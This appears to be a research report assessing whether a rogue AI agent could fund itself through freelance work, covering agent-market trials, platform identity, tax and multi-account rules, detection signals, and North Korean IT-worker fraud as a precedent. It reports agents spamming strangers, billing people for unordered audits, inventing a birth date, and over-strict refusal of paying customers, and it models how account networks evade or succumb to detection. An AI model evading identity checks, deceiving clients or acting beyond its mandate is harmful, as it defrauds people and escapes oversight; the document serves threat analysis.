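In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) set up a market of 25 agents running on five inexpensive models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2. The 234 tasks included data queries and professional work such as editing documents. Each agent handed its own tasks to others and bid for theirs. The agents did the work and paid for the computing. The buyer had to pay at least half the agreed price and decided after seeing the work whether to pay the rest.

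Trading produced 1.58 times as much surplus (the value of the work minus its computing cost) per completed task as having each agent do its own tasks. The surplus is weak evidence about real margins, because Liu and colleagues set the value of each task at five times a standard model's computing cost, and higher still for hard tasks. The payment results are more useful. Buyers paid less than 95% of the agreed price for 14% of the work that was good enough. Since they had to pay at least half, a competent seller would lose at most 7% of its income on average, or $14 per $200 job. The buyers were also AI models, and human clients may be fairer or harsher.

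Liu and colleagues also found that contracts for a single task lost money, even with the fivefold markup. The computing needed to read offers, write bids and judge results cost more than one task could cover, so every contract had to bundle ten similar tasks. A $200 freelance job is much larger than most of these tasks and can cover more overhead. But if the agent wins only one bid in 50 and spends $2 per posting to read the client's files and work out whether it could do the job, it spends $100 for each contract it wins. That is more than half of the $170 it would receive.

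## What happened when agents looked for paid work

The calculations so far assume either that the agent already has a contract or that it wins work at a given rate. During 2026, research groups and hobbyists gave agents real accounts and told them to earn money, but few of those agents found a paying client.

### Two trials with real bank accounts

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial of seven agents, each running on a different leading model. Each agent had 72 hours, $300 in a bank account, a computer, an email address and a Stripe account for processing card payments. Their only instruction was to make as much money as possible.

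At least three of the seven agents decided to sell a service. Qwen 3.8 offered audits of public code, Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés, and GPT-5.6 Sol promised to fix a company's landing page within 48 hours. Together, the seven sent 2,797 emails, drew 11 real visitors to their sites and earned nothing, apart from $5 that Grok paid itself. They spent about $360 of their money, and computing cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent.

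Almost all of the agents were idle for most of the three days. Grok collected 373 addresses from a forum thread for job seekers and sent them so many offers that one recipient started a public thread to complain. When email providers blocked Qwen's messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for audits they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices. Any payments would not have counted as legitimate income, because billing people for work they had not ordered is close to fraud.

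Andon Labs, another research group, used stronger models and stricter rules in a trial that began on November 30. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. The agents could not email strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get from a chatbot. The rules also barred human help, which Astra requested 21 times.

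All 15 businesses lost money. They made 12 sales for $825.91 and lost a combined $2,742, not counting computing costs. Fable made 11 of the sales, and most of its revenue came from two services. One prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, and the other designed funeral programmes on the day they were ordered. A translation service found one customer.

Finding customers was expensive for both services. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists four sales and a loss of $134 for the energy-code business. Since its revenue was $316, it must have spent about $450, or $112 for every $79 sale. The funeral business spent about $420 for every $169 sale.

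All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Assuming the energy-code business spent its whole $450 on ads, it would have taken in roughly $740 at the human rate and made a profit of $290. But the $400 per agent that Bottleneck Labs paid for computing would have turned that profit back into a loss.

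### What operators reported

Other agents looked for jobs on marketplaces, including new ones built for AI agents, which mostly pay in cryptocurrency. The evidence here comes from blog posts by the agents or the people who ran them.

*25 Bids, 0 Acceptances* describes Aurora, an agent running on Claude Opus with its own crypto wallet. Aurora looked at more than 15 platforms over two or three days and managed to register on six. On one of them, NEAR AI Agent Market, it made 25 bids of about $1.50 to $8 each and won no jobs. The marketplace had not yet awarded a job to anyone, so these bids can't be used to estimate a win rate.

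sami openlife, in *What Happens When an AI Agent Tries to Get a Job*, is an agent with $600 to last about a month, or $20 a day. In its first four days it bid for four jobs on the same marketplace, each with 17 to 29 rival bidders. It also submitted four pieces of code for bounties worth $375 and published eight articles, which drew about 21 views. It earned nothing.

*I Set Up an AI Agent to Hunt for Online Income* describes how Hopkins Jesse had an agent look for code bounties for a week. The agent assessed 23 opportunities, identified four scams and submitted two fixes. One project accepted the fix but never paid. The other fix, which could earn $250 from the software company Expensify, was still under review.

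In *An AI agent tried to make money online for a day*, EmaadS gave Claude Opus 4.8 a broader goal and little help. The agent examined 16 ways of earning money, built some small games and a cost calculator, and entered two hackathons, but sold nothing.

Edvisage Global's *I Registered My AI Agent on a Freelance Marketplace* describes an agent that checked the marketplace ClawGig every 20 minutes overnight and found no open jobs in any category, so it had nothing to bid on. Its operator expected to pay $0.002 to assess a job and $0.05 to do one, so even very low-paying jobs would have been profitable.

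*I Ran AI Agents on Task Platforms for 30 Days*, by 吴桥, is one of the few logs showing any income. The agents completed 47 tasks, were paid for six and earned about $18 in nine days. The operator spent half an hour a day maintaining them, so they earned about $4 per hour of human work, before subtracting computing costs.

Trends.vc's *How AI Became Worth Less Than The Workers It Replaced* describes an operator who put an agent on seven job boards in one night. One of the boards awarded the agent 192 tasks and paid $0.

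| Trial | Model | Time | Human help | Spent | Earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck Labs | Seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 | 72 hours | Set up the accounts | About $3,160 | $0 |
| Andon Labs | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon | 77 hours | Set up the accounts | About $3,570 plus computing | $826 |
| Aurora | Claude Opus, version not given | 2–3 days | Not given | Not given | $0 |
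| sami openlife | Not given | 4 days | Not given | Not given; $600 monthly budget | $0 |
| Hopkins Jesse | Not given | 1 week | About 8 hours | Nothing, by his account | $0 |
| EmaadS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 day | Little | Not given | $0 |
| Edvisage Global | Claude Haiku and Sonnet | Overnight | Wrote the scripts | $0 | $0 |
| 吴桥 | Not given | 9 days | 30 minutes a day | Not given | About $18 |
| Trends.vc | Not given | 1 night | Registered the agent | Not given | $0 |

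The operators' logs are small, and nobody has checked them. Some of the numbers are inconsistent. 吴桥 gives a win rate of about 20%, but six out of 47 is 13%. Aurora values the NEAR token at about $1, while sami openlife values it at about $4.

These accounts are also a biased sample, since people choose what to publish and a success makes good advertising. Most people whose agents earn nothing probably never write about it. *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026) describes a business making $8,374 a month after 13 days, in which a man clicked the buttons his agent told him to click. The $19,915 in Reliable Data Engineering's *An AI Agent Made $19,915 in 8 Hours* (2026) was a score on 220 test tasks, for which no client paid anything. An agent called Blaze reported a "pipeline" of $5,850, which consisted of prizes it had entered for but not yet won.

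Publishing a failure can also attract readers or customers. Sami openlife's personal stories got about ten times as many views as its technical articles, and Edvisage Global sells add-ons for agents. *We're Two AI Agents Offering Freelance Services for $79*, by big c, is itself an advertisement and offers résumé rewrites for $19. But anyone whose agent makes money has good reason to say nothing, because publicity could attract rivals or a ban. The logs are therefore more useful for showing how attempts fail than how often they fail.

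### How the attempts failed

The most common problem on the agent marketplaces was a lack of real buyers. ClawGig had none. *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?* by sami openlife reports that NEAR AI Agent Market had 931 agents and a total volume of $16,300, or about $17.50 per agent. Some jobs there involved promoting the idea of agents earning money. In April, one buyer wanted a chatbot that would present the marketplace to agents as their main source of income (NEAR AI Agent Market, 2026). In May, the same buyer offered 2 NEAR for a software package to help agents find jobs there. The buyer's April advertisement mentions more than 1,000 jobs awarded and "50+" completed. By May, the number awarded had risen to 1,500 but the number completed was still "50+", so winning a job there may rarely lead to payment.

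Agents that approached people directly did no better. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that the news site Futurism received in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. One of these agents, Yun, had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20, and its listing had received no orders in 26 days. Many of the agents offered to write articles, but Futurism doesn't publish AI writing and could get it free from ChatGPT. *Штучний інтелект навчився жалітися на нестачу грошей і шукати роботу* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 30 such emails in a few days. The founder of iLands said the company had not told its agents to send the emails.

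Other attempts failed because the agent had no verified identity. Aurora ruled out Upwork, Fiverr and most bounty programmes for this reason, and sami openlife's first bid on the NEAR marketplace failed because it had no working payout account. Some models also refuse to lie on forms. In the Andon Labs trial, Fable would not enter a false birth date, while Gemini made one up twice. A rogue agent might be more willing to lie than Fable, but it would still face checks designed to stop bots. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the agent could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt to promote an app.

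Even on sites where agents could register, they couldn't get jobs because they had no reputation. Every task that sami openlife found on the site Claw Earn required either an X account with at least 1,000 followers or a certain level of social media activity. Aurora listed three services on another marketplace, Moltlaunch, and received no orders, although the most successful agent there had completed 16 tasks.

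Agents also chose their jobs badly. Sami openlife submitted all four of its pieces of code to the same bounty project, which already had more than 30 competing submissions. Hopkins Jesse also found that project but judged it a scam, because it had only one star on GitHub (roughly, one person had bookmarked it) and had accepted none of the submissions. Aurora made 14 contributions, nominally worth $1,200, to a project that paid in its own token, and then the maintainer stopped responding. In the Andon Labs trial, GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly.

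There is little evidence that poor work was to blame, mainly because so few clients saw the agents' work. Some of the 41 tasks for which 吴桥's agents won nothing may have failed on quality. One programmer publicly called Qwen's code audit useful, but he had received it free in exchange for commenting on it.

### Whether trust is the real obstacle

Aurora and EmaadS both conclude that agents can do the work and that a lack of trust keeps them from being paid. Aurora's evidence of its ability includes 14 web scrapers it built in an afternoon and a program that passed 52 tests. But an agent's view of its own work is weak evidence, because AI models tend to judge work leniently.

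Stronger support comes from open-source software, where developers often use agents on their own projects. According to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 45% of the contributions from GitHub's Copilot, about two-thirds of those from Cursor and Claude, and an even larger share of those from OpenAI's Codex. This suggests that agents' code is often good enough when a person the project trusts submits it. But that person also picks the task and can fix the code first, and a freelance agent would have to do both alone.

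The two research trials removed part of the trust problem by giving agents bank accounts and access to card payments. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents still earned nothing. In the Andon Labs trial, all three models had the same accounts and no customer reviews, yet four of Fable's five businesses sold something, compared with one of the ten run by the other two models. Some of the difference may be luck, and Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. But strangers paid an average of $169 for a funeral programme from a website at most three days old. A seller with no reputation can find customers if it has the skill to choose a service people need urgently and buy ads efficiently.

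The claim about trust fits the large freelance platforms, where agents without a person behind them could not bid. It fits the agent marketplaces less well, because Aurora and others could register there without proving who they were and found hardly anyone willing to pay. Even on the large platforms, identity may not be the only barrier. According to CDO Magazine, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, has said that agents don't understand the work well enough. The magazine adds that they failed to create accounts and carry out tasks through the site. Upwork sells access to human freelancers, so it has an interest in Brown's view.

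Better models may earn more, but few people have tried them. No model named in the marketplace logs is newer than Claude Opus 4.8, which did far worse than Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index. Andon Labs used the newest models, and its agents took in $826, while Bottleneck Labs' agents had earned nothing. But Andon Labs' agents also had more money to spend and followed different rules.

Charity fundraising isn't paid work, but it offers another comparison across models. In 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment, raised about $2,000 for charity with active help from people. A later group of stronger models raised less, according to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*. AI Digest warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the first group had the advantage of novelty. A test that better separated the effects of trust and skill would give a model such as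 Fable 5.2 an established Upwork account with good reviews and let it bid for jobs by itself.

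## Identity, tax and payout rules on freelance platforms

Upwork's current rules would not let Fable 5.2 bid for jobs on its own, even from an established account with good reviews. An agent can now handle most of the steps, but a person has to approve its proposals and accept each offer. Upwork (2026) opened its marketplace to agents on August 10, after noticing agents trying to log in for users who wanted to hire someone. Its connector links AI tools such as Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor to a user's account.

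Upwork says an agent can use the connector for Claude to search for jobs, draft proposals, message the client on an existing contract and submit finished files. Most of these actions start as drafts that the user approves. Accepting an offer is legally binding, so the user has to do that on Upwork's website. If an agent wins one bid in 50, as in the earlier example, its owner has to approve 50 proposals and accept one offer per contract, which takes about 25 minutes at half a minute each. That is worthwhile for a job with an expected profit of $133, but a rogue agent has nobody to give these approvals.

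### What the terms allow

Three marketplaces show how much the rules vary: Upwork, Fiverr and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks such as labelling pictures.

| | Upwork | Fiverr | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the rules | Terms dated July 20, 2026; help pages undated | Undated | Undated, but with a notice about July 30, 2026 |
| Who may hold an account | An adult using their real name, with one main account | An adult who can form a binding contract, with one account | An adult who can bind themselves or their company, with one account |
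| Sharing an account | Prohibited, as is selling one | No selling accounts, or lending personal details to create new ones | Nobody else may do tasks through it |

None of these platforms offers an AI agent its own seller account. Fiverr came closest in February 2025, when it began letting freelancers train an AI model on their own work and sell what the model produces. CCStartup's *Fiverr now lets gig workers train AI on their own work* (2025) reports that freelancers set the prices, so they sell the model from their own accounts. Fiverr also has a connector for Claude, but Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins* describes it as a way to find and hire freelancers, so it is a tool for clients.

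Upwork restricts automation outside its own connector. Its *Use bots and other automation properly* prohibits unapproved programs that act faster or more often than a person could, with penalties from a warning to a permanent block. Users can apply for an API key, a credential that lets their software exchange data with Upwork directly, but even with a key they may not send proposals in bulk. An agent therefore can't make up for a poor win rate by bidding on everything. Fiverr prohibits automated mass messages and bars sellers from sending clients any unsolicited advertisements.

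The platforms differ most in their rules on work done by AI. Amazon Mechanical Turk is the strictest. Under its *Participation Agreement*, workers promise not to use automated methods in place of their own intelligence and judgment. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* allows scripts that help workers find tasks, but if a worker uses scripts to complete tasks, Amazon may close the account and keep the balance. The site closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, so a new agent probably couldn't join.

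Fiverr permits AI in every category of service to support the freelancer's own skill. Fiverr's *Our Community Standards* prohibit using AI to replace that skill and require sellers to refine and tailor its output. If they don't, Fiverr may cancel the order and refund the client. Taken literally, this rules out an agent that does the whole job, even if its owner discloses it. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because an agent can also tailor a script to a client's brief. Fiverr's shorter and seemingly older *Community Standards* only required customized work for each order and told clients who wanted no AI to say so.

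Upwork mostly lets clients and freelancers decide whether AI can be used. Under Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023), relying heavily on AI counts as misrepresentation if the client has restricted AI use or if the use violates someone else's rights. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* reports that Upwork strengthened its rules on AI and communication in September 2025. An older list of Upwork rules also let freelancers subcontract fixed-price jobs, so the named seller didn't have to do all the work personally.

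During an invitation-only trial of the new connector in July 2026, every proposal or message from an agent had to carry a label showing that an AI had produced it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary of the trial's terms, adds that users were responsible for everything their agents did. Upwork doesn't mention the label in its August announcement or its instructions for Claude, so the requirement may no longer apply. A label could make it harder to win jobs. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people judged the credibility of identical content differently when it was labelled as AI-assisted.

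### The checks a seller goes through

If the rogue agent from the opening section tried to register on Upwork as "Daniel Reyes", it would need little proof of identity. Upwork may send a code to a phone number, and in 2025 it added more CAPTCHA tests at sign-in, password resets and phone verification to stop bots. A CAPTCHA can suggest that the user is human but doesn't verify their identity.

The identity check is much more demanding. Upwork accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards and some other official documents. All except passports must show a name, photo, signature, date of birth and address. Upwork may also take a photo by phone or hold a short video call to confirm that the person on the document matches the profile photo. Some sellers also have to prove their address, according to Upwork's *How to verify your identity with a government ID*. An account that passes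 both the document and face checks is tied to a living person who appears in a government's records and was present for the check.

Upwork says new sellers might have to verify their identity, so some may start work before it asks them to. Once asked, they have seven days to complete the check. Those who don't can't send proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return their money to clients. Upwork permanently suspends anyone who deliberately submits a false document, and may report the attempt. Fiverr also prohibits false documents, and bans using AI-generated images or video to impersonate someone when creating or verifying an account.

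A late account check can cost a seller more than an early one. When clients don't respond, payment takes about 19 days to become available. A seller finishing one $170 stock-list script a day would then have about $3,200 waiting (19 × $170) if Upwork froze the account.

Sellers next fill in a tax form. For American citizens, residents and companies, this is the W-9, which asks for a name and a taxpayer number, usually a social security number for an individual. Upwork blocks withdrawals if the form is missing or the number is invalid. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, flags an error in the number, the seller has 15 days to correct it and avoid having tax withheld.

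Individuals outside the United States use a W-8BEN, and foreign companies use a W-8BEN-E. Sellers give their country of tax residence and a tax number from that country, and sign under penalty of perjury. This ties the account to a taxpayer who can be prosecuted for lying. According to Upwork's 2022 *Non-U.S. Taxpayer Information Reporting Updates*, a freelancer without a new form on file would have 30% of future earnings withheld. On the stock-list script, that would be $60 if Upwork withheld it before taking its fee, or $51 if after.

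Upwork requires the same name on the identity document, the tax form and the withdrawal method. Banks are also legally required to identify their customers, so a seller who withdraws to a bank account has usually passed a second identity check at the bank. Amazon Mechanical Turk pays workers through American bank accounts or in Amazon gift cards, may ask for proof of identity, and doesn't let two workers share a bank account.

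Upwork verifies some sellers' identities again periodically, and also when it detects a mismatch or when a suspended account resumes activity. Tax forms also need renewing. Google, which collects them from people it pays, says the IRS requires it to renew forms from outside the United States at least every three years, or sooner if the payee's circumstances change. A person who helps an agent open an account therefore has to remain available for as long as the account earns money, including for any further video calls.

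### What platforms tell the tax authorities

Platforms collect tax details partly because governments require them to report what sellers earn. In the United States they use Form 1099-K, which lists a seller's name, taxpayer number and gross payments for the year. It is the only form Upwork normally sends to freelancers. Fiverr's *W-9 collection* says Fiverr also sends it to the tax authorities when the law requires.

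Since a 2025 change in the law, federal reporting has been mandatory only for sellers who receive more than $20,000 from more than 200 transactions in a year, though some states set lower limits. Someone selling $200 scripts would pass both federal limits on the 201st sale, at $40,200 for the year. Income below the limits is still taxable, and an American seller on Upwork needs a valid W-9 to withdraw any earnings.

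The European Union's rules apply to much smaller sellers. Its DAC7 directive, in force for platforms since January 2023, covers sellers who live in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. Each year, the platform reports their names, addresses, dates of birth, tax numbers and quarterly earnings, plus the bank account it pays if it has those details. The exemption for small sellers covers only goods, so even a single $200 script can be reportable. If a seller still hasn't supplied the details after two reminders and at least 60 days, the platform must close the account or withhold payment.

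DAC7 defines a personal service as work done by one or more individuals, so a job done entirely by an AI may not qualify. This does little to help an agent, because the platform asks for the seller's details without first establishing who will do the work.

These reports can also expose a false identity after it has passed the first checks. If an agent used a real person's tax number, that person could receive a tax demand for income from scripts they never wrote. Because this might happen more than a year after the first sale, the reports are better at limiting how long an account lasts than at preventing it from opening.

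### Why an agent cannot be the seller in law

Only parties that the law recognises as persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies, can enter a contract. An AI agent is neither, but software can make contracts on somebody's behalf. Since around 2000, American law has recognised contracts formed by "electronic agents", such as automatic ordering systems, if the program's actions can be attributed to a person or organisation, which is then bound by them. If a company's agent agrees to write the stock-list script, the company owes the shop a script and the shop owes the company $200.

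When Daniel Reyes agrees to write it, no such party is visible. The shop therefore has nobody to sue, and the agent can't take legal action if the shop refuses to pay. If a court attributed the agent's actions to whoever built or launched it, that person could also have a better claim to the $200 than the agent does.

The agent would also depend heavily on the platform's goodwill. According to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*, another machine-written summary, Upwork can hold or redirect money in escrow accounts at its discretion, and users must take disputes to individual arbitration instead of court. Unlike a human freelancer, an agent has no legal standing to bring such a case, and filing it under the name Daniel Reyes would invite questions about who he is.

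The United States taxes individuals, companies, estates and trusts. An agent is none of these, and it can't get a Social Security number. A business can get an employer identification number, but the application has to name a human who controls the business. An agent therefore can't owe tax, although its owner usually owes tax on what it earns. If the agent is rogue, the tax authority has no obvious person to collect the tax from.

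The identity, tax and payout rules are simple to meet if a company owns the agent, because the company is the seller and puts its own taxpayer identification number on the W-9. The agent has the same legal position as the company's accounting software. Fiverr holds sellers fully accountable for errors in their work, whether or not they used AI.

As the owner, the company would also owe tax on its agents' profits. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, it would pay $28 on the script's expected profit of $133 and keep $105. It could usually avoid this tax by spending the profit on more computing in the same year, because computing is a business expense. A company that reinvests this way to run more agents would therefore lose little of their income to tax while their number is growing.

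### Which sellers the checks stop

A company that sells AI work openly can pass every identity, tax and payout check with its own documents, so the platforms' rules on AI matter more to it. Amazon Mechanical Turk would not accept its work, and Fiverr might not if the agent worked without a human contribution. Upwork is the most open of the three, but a person has to remain involved in each contract.

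The same checks don't catch a freelancer who secretly has an AI do the work, because his passport, face, tax number and bank account are all real, and he can appear on any later video call himself. Only the rules on AI use and disclosure could stop him, and they are hard to enforce. Hwang and colleagues hired freelancers through several platforms for their research and found that the platforms offered no tools for detecting AI use. Many freelancers mention using AI only when a client asks. Upwork's *Represent yourself authentically* prohibits account holders from letting anyone else log in and work on their behalf, but Upwork's own connector now lets an AI do much of this with the account holder's approval.

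This gap matters less than it might seem for whether AI could escape human control, because the money goes to the freelancer. He can spend it on himself or stop using the AI, and the authorities know where to find him.

A rogue agent fails the identity check first, because it has no identity document and no face. It also has no tax number or bank account of its own. Programming skill wouldn't help, because none of these checks covers the seller's work.

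Such an agent could try to work through a willing person's account, which the platforms prohibit. Even if nobody noticed, the earnings would go to a bank account in that person's name. The person could keep the money or close the account at any time, so the agent would again depend on a human sponsor.

The published rules don't show how often a false identity gets past the platforms' checks. Models have improved quickly on the AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, which include simplified identity checks, so the platforms' checks could become less effective over time.

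## Running many seller accounts at once

Even if an agent gets one seller account past all these checks, its copies can't open more. Upwork allows each person one main account for life, so someone who closed theirs years ago can't open another. It argues that a second account would let sellers hide poor feedback or misrepresent their experience. Fiverr also allows only one account, and may permanently suspend every account involved if a user opens more.

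### What one account can earn

The most an agent can earn from a single account depends little on how fast it works. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours and paid $200, so a person working 46 hours a week could finish four. After a 15% fee, that is $680 a week, or about $35,000 a year before computing costs. An agent might finish the same four projects in an afternoon, but an account that supposedly belongs to one person will attract attention if it delivers 40 every week. Fixed-price jobs don't require sellers to log their hours, so the agent can deliver somewhat more than a person could.

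Bidding is another limit. If an agent wins one bid in 50, it has to send 200 proposals a week to get four contracts, and Upwork prohibits sending proposals in bulk. Each new copy of the agent is as skilled as the first, but its profile has no reviews, so clients have little reason to choose it.

A company that sells AI work openly has less need for extra accounts. Upwork lets an account holder set up an agency and manage projects under its brand, although each person in the agency needs their own account. The company can also sell through its own website. The one-account rule therefore matters most to sellers who hide who they are.

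### How platforms connect accounts

Platforms keep their exact methods private, but governments have published warning signs for them to look for. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) carries a joint alert from several countries, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). Its signs include:

- several accounts that use the same identity document or network address
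- a payment account in a different name from the seller's
- frequent changes to names, contact details or bank accounts
- unusually long logins or unnaturally high working hours
- signs that several people operate one account.

A shared computer can connect two accounts in the same way, as can the same face in two identity checks. Transactions can also connect accounts, and Workana's *Reasons for suspension of bids and accounts closure* lists contracts between related accounts as grounds for closing them. Writing style is probably weaker evidence. Copies of one model may write alike and make the same mistakes, but so may thousands of honest freelancers who use that model.

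A match can prompt the platform to investigate the other accounts. Amazon Mechanical Turk warns on its blog, *Happenings at MTurk*, that it may close all related accounts if a worker creates many to manipulate the site. An agency called Updevision complained in a public petition that Upwork suspended five of its accounts at once in May 2025, including those of key team members. Only the agency's side of the story is public.

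Suspension also delays payment. According to Fiverr's *How we enforce policies*, a suspended freelancer must wait 90 days to withdraw available funds.

| Platform and period | Accounts suspended or blocked | Successful appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upwork, 2024 | 184,914 | 4,054 of 9,894 against permanent suspension |
| Fiverr, EU, February 17 to December 31, 2024 | 845,361 for "account violations" | 1,150 of 6,825 by blocked users, for any reason |
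| Malt, 2025 | 32 freelancers and 2,309 clients | No appeals |

These figures come from Upwork, Fiverr's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report 2024* and Malt, a smaller European marketplace. They are hard to compare because each company counts different things. Fiverr's "account violations" seem to cover much more than duplicate accounts, and many of the blocked users may never have sold anything. In the same category, Fiverr took away the right to sell from only 1,235 sellers.

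Upwork received 110,487 appeals in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024, and approved 32,980. It had made appealing easier, so the increase doesn't show that it suspended more people. The high success rates show that platforms often restrict accounts they later restore. None of these reports states how long a false account typically stays open, so the loss rates in the next example are assumptions.

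### A hundred accounts with one link

Suppose an agent runs 100 accounts, and each has a 5% chance of being closed in any month. If the closures are independent, the agent loses about five accounts in the first month. After a year without replacements, it has an average of 100 × 0.95^12 ≈ 54 left, with about a 95% chance of having between 44 and 64. The agent can replace the losses by opening five accounts a month, and the chance of losing all 100 in the same month is practically zero.

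Now suppose that all 100 accounts depend on one payout account, which has a 5% chance of discovery each month, and that nothing else closes them. The average after a year is still 54 accounts, but the agent has a 54% chance of keeping all 100 and a 46% chance of having none. Opening more accounts that depend on the same payout account doesn't reduce the risk of losing them all.

Even this may be too optimistic, because each extra account gives the platform another chance to discover the link. If each account again has an independent 5% chance of being closed each month, and any closure leads the platform to the others, the chance that the network survives a month is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If only one closure in 20 exposes the link, each account has a 0.25% chance per month of bringing down the rest, and the monthly risk of losing a 100-account network is 1 − 0.9975^100, or 22%.

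| What closes the accounts | Chance of losing the whole network in a month | Chance that the network survives a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent closures | Practically zero | Practically 100% |
| One shared cause with a 5% monthly risk | 5% | 54% |
| Separate closures, one in 20 of which exposes the link | 22% | 5% |
| Separate closures, all of which expose the link | 99.4% | Practically zero |

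The table assumes that the agent immediately replaces any account it loses separately.

With ten accounts, if one closure in 20 exposes the link between them, the monthly risk of exposure falls to 2.5%, and the network has a 74% chance of surviving a year. A network ten times as large lasts about a tenth as long, so either size gets about 400 account-months of work on average before exposure (1 ÷ 0.0025). On these assumptions, adding accounts earns the agent money sooner, which it can reinvest, but doesn't increase the total earned from the accounts.

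If each account earns $680 a week, the 19-day payment delay leaves 100 accounts with about $185,000 in unpaid earnings at any time. A platform that suspended them together could freeze all of it while the agent still had to pay for servers. The accounts may also share a cloud provider, a crypto wallet or a human helper, and losing any of these could stop every copy even if no platform noticed that the accounts were connected.

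### North Korea's remote workers

The nearest human precedent is North Korea's programme of IT workers, who take real remote jobs under false identities and send most of their wages to the state. In *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that tracks violations of UN sanctions, reported teams in at least eight countries. It estimated that 1,000 to 1,500 of the workers, the overwhelming majority, were in China.

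The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that a North Korean IT worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025). The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the whole programme's earnings at nearly $800 million in 2024. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat* gives a range of $350 million to $800 million a year.

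These estimates don't fit together well. If 1,500 workers earned $10,000 a month each, they would bring in $180 million a year. They would have to average $233,000 a year each to bring in $350 million, and $533,000 each to bring in $800 million. US authorities say individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year. Workers inside North Korea may account for part of the gap, since the MSMT's count for China leaves them out. If they don't account for the rest, the estimate of the total is too high or the estimate of typical earnings is too low.

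The workers depend heavily on people in the countries where they find jobs. Many US employers send new staff a laptop, and a helper keeps it running at home so the worker can use it from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these computers a laptop farm. Fortune (2025) reports that Christina Chapman, in Arizona, charged the workers $176,850 for her help, which included filling out identity forms.

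Other helpers received a small share of the wages. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (2026) reports that Matthew Knoot received $15,100, while companies paid the workers he helped more than $250,000. Erick Prince received $89,000 from a scheme that brought in more than $943,000. Their shares were about 6% and 9%, less than the 15% platform fee in the earlier examples.

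| Announced | Helpers | Workers' earnings | Companies deceived | Identities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Several people in the US and Ukraine | Over $2.2 million | Over 136 | Over 18 |
| February 2026 | Oleksandr Didenko | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | 40 | Up to 871 |
| April 2026 | Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | Over $5 million | Over 100 | At least 80 |
| May 2026 | Knoot and Prince | Over $1.2 million | Nearly 70 | Not given |
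| October 2026 | Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena (charged, not convicted) | Over $3 million | About 70 | Not given |

The November figures come from the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes*. They probably overlap with later rows, since Didenko pleaded guilty that week. The April figures come from the Justice Department. HR Dive reports prison sentences of nine years for Kejia Wang and almost eight for Zhenxing Wang.

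Didenko's case is the closest to an agent with many seller accounts. He ran a website, Upworksell.com, where workers could buy or rent stolen identities to use on freelance platforms. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports that he managed up to 871 identities. If the workers earned less than $1 million in total, they averaged under $1,150 per identity, so many identities probably earned little or nothing. The site gave investigators a way into the whole business, and in May 2024 the department seized it and redirected its traffic to the FBI.

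Other networks ended with searches of helpers' homes. FBI agents searched Knoot's house in August 2023, after his laptop farm had run for about a year. In September 2026, they went to more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of about 187 devices, charges against 14 people, and two arrests. Greig (2026) notes in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the department did not say whether the charges came from the Texas raids.

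Some networks lasted much longer than the 20 months that a 5% monthly risk would imply. Prince's ran for about four years, and prosecutors say Bostelle and Pena helped workers from 2019 to 2026. An average life of four years would mean a monthly risk of about 2%, but that figure is very rough because it leaves out undiscovered networks and false accounts that platforms closed immediately. Individual jobs seem to have ended much sooner. In the cases above with a dollar total, workers earned roughly $16,000 to $50,000 per company, which is only a few months' pay for many of them.

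### How far the comparison goes

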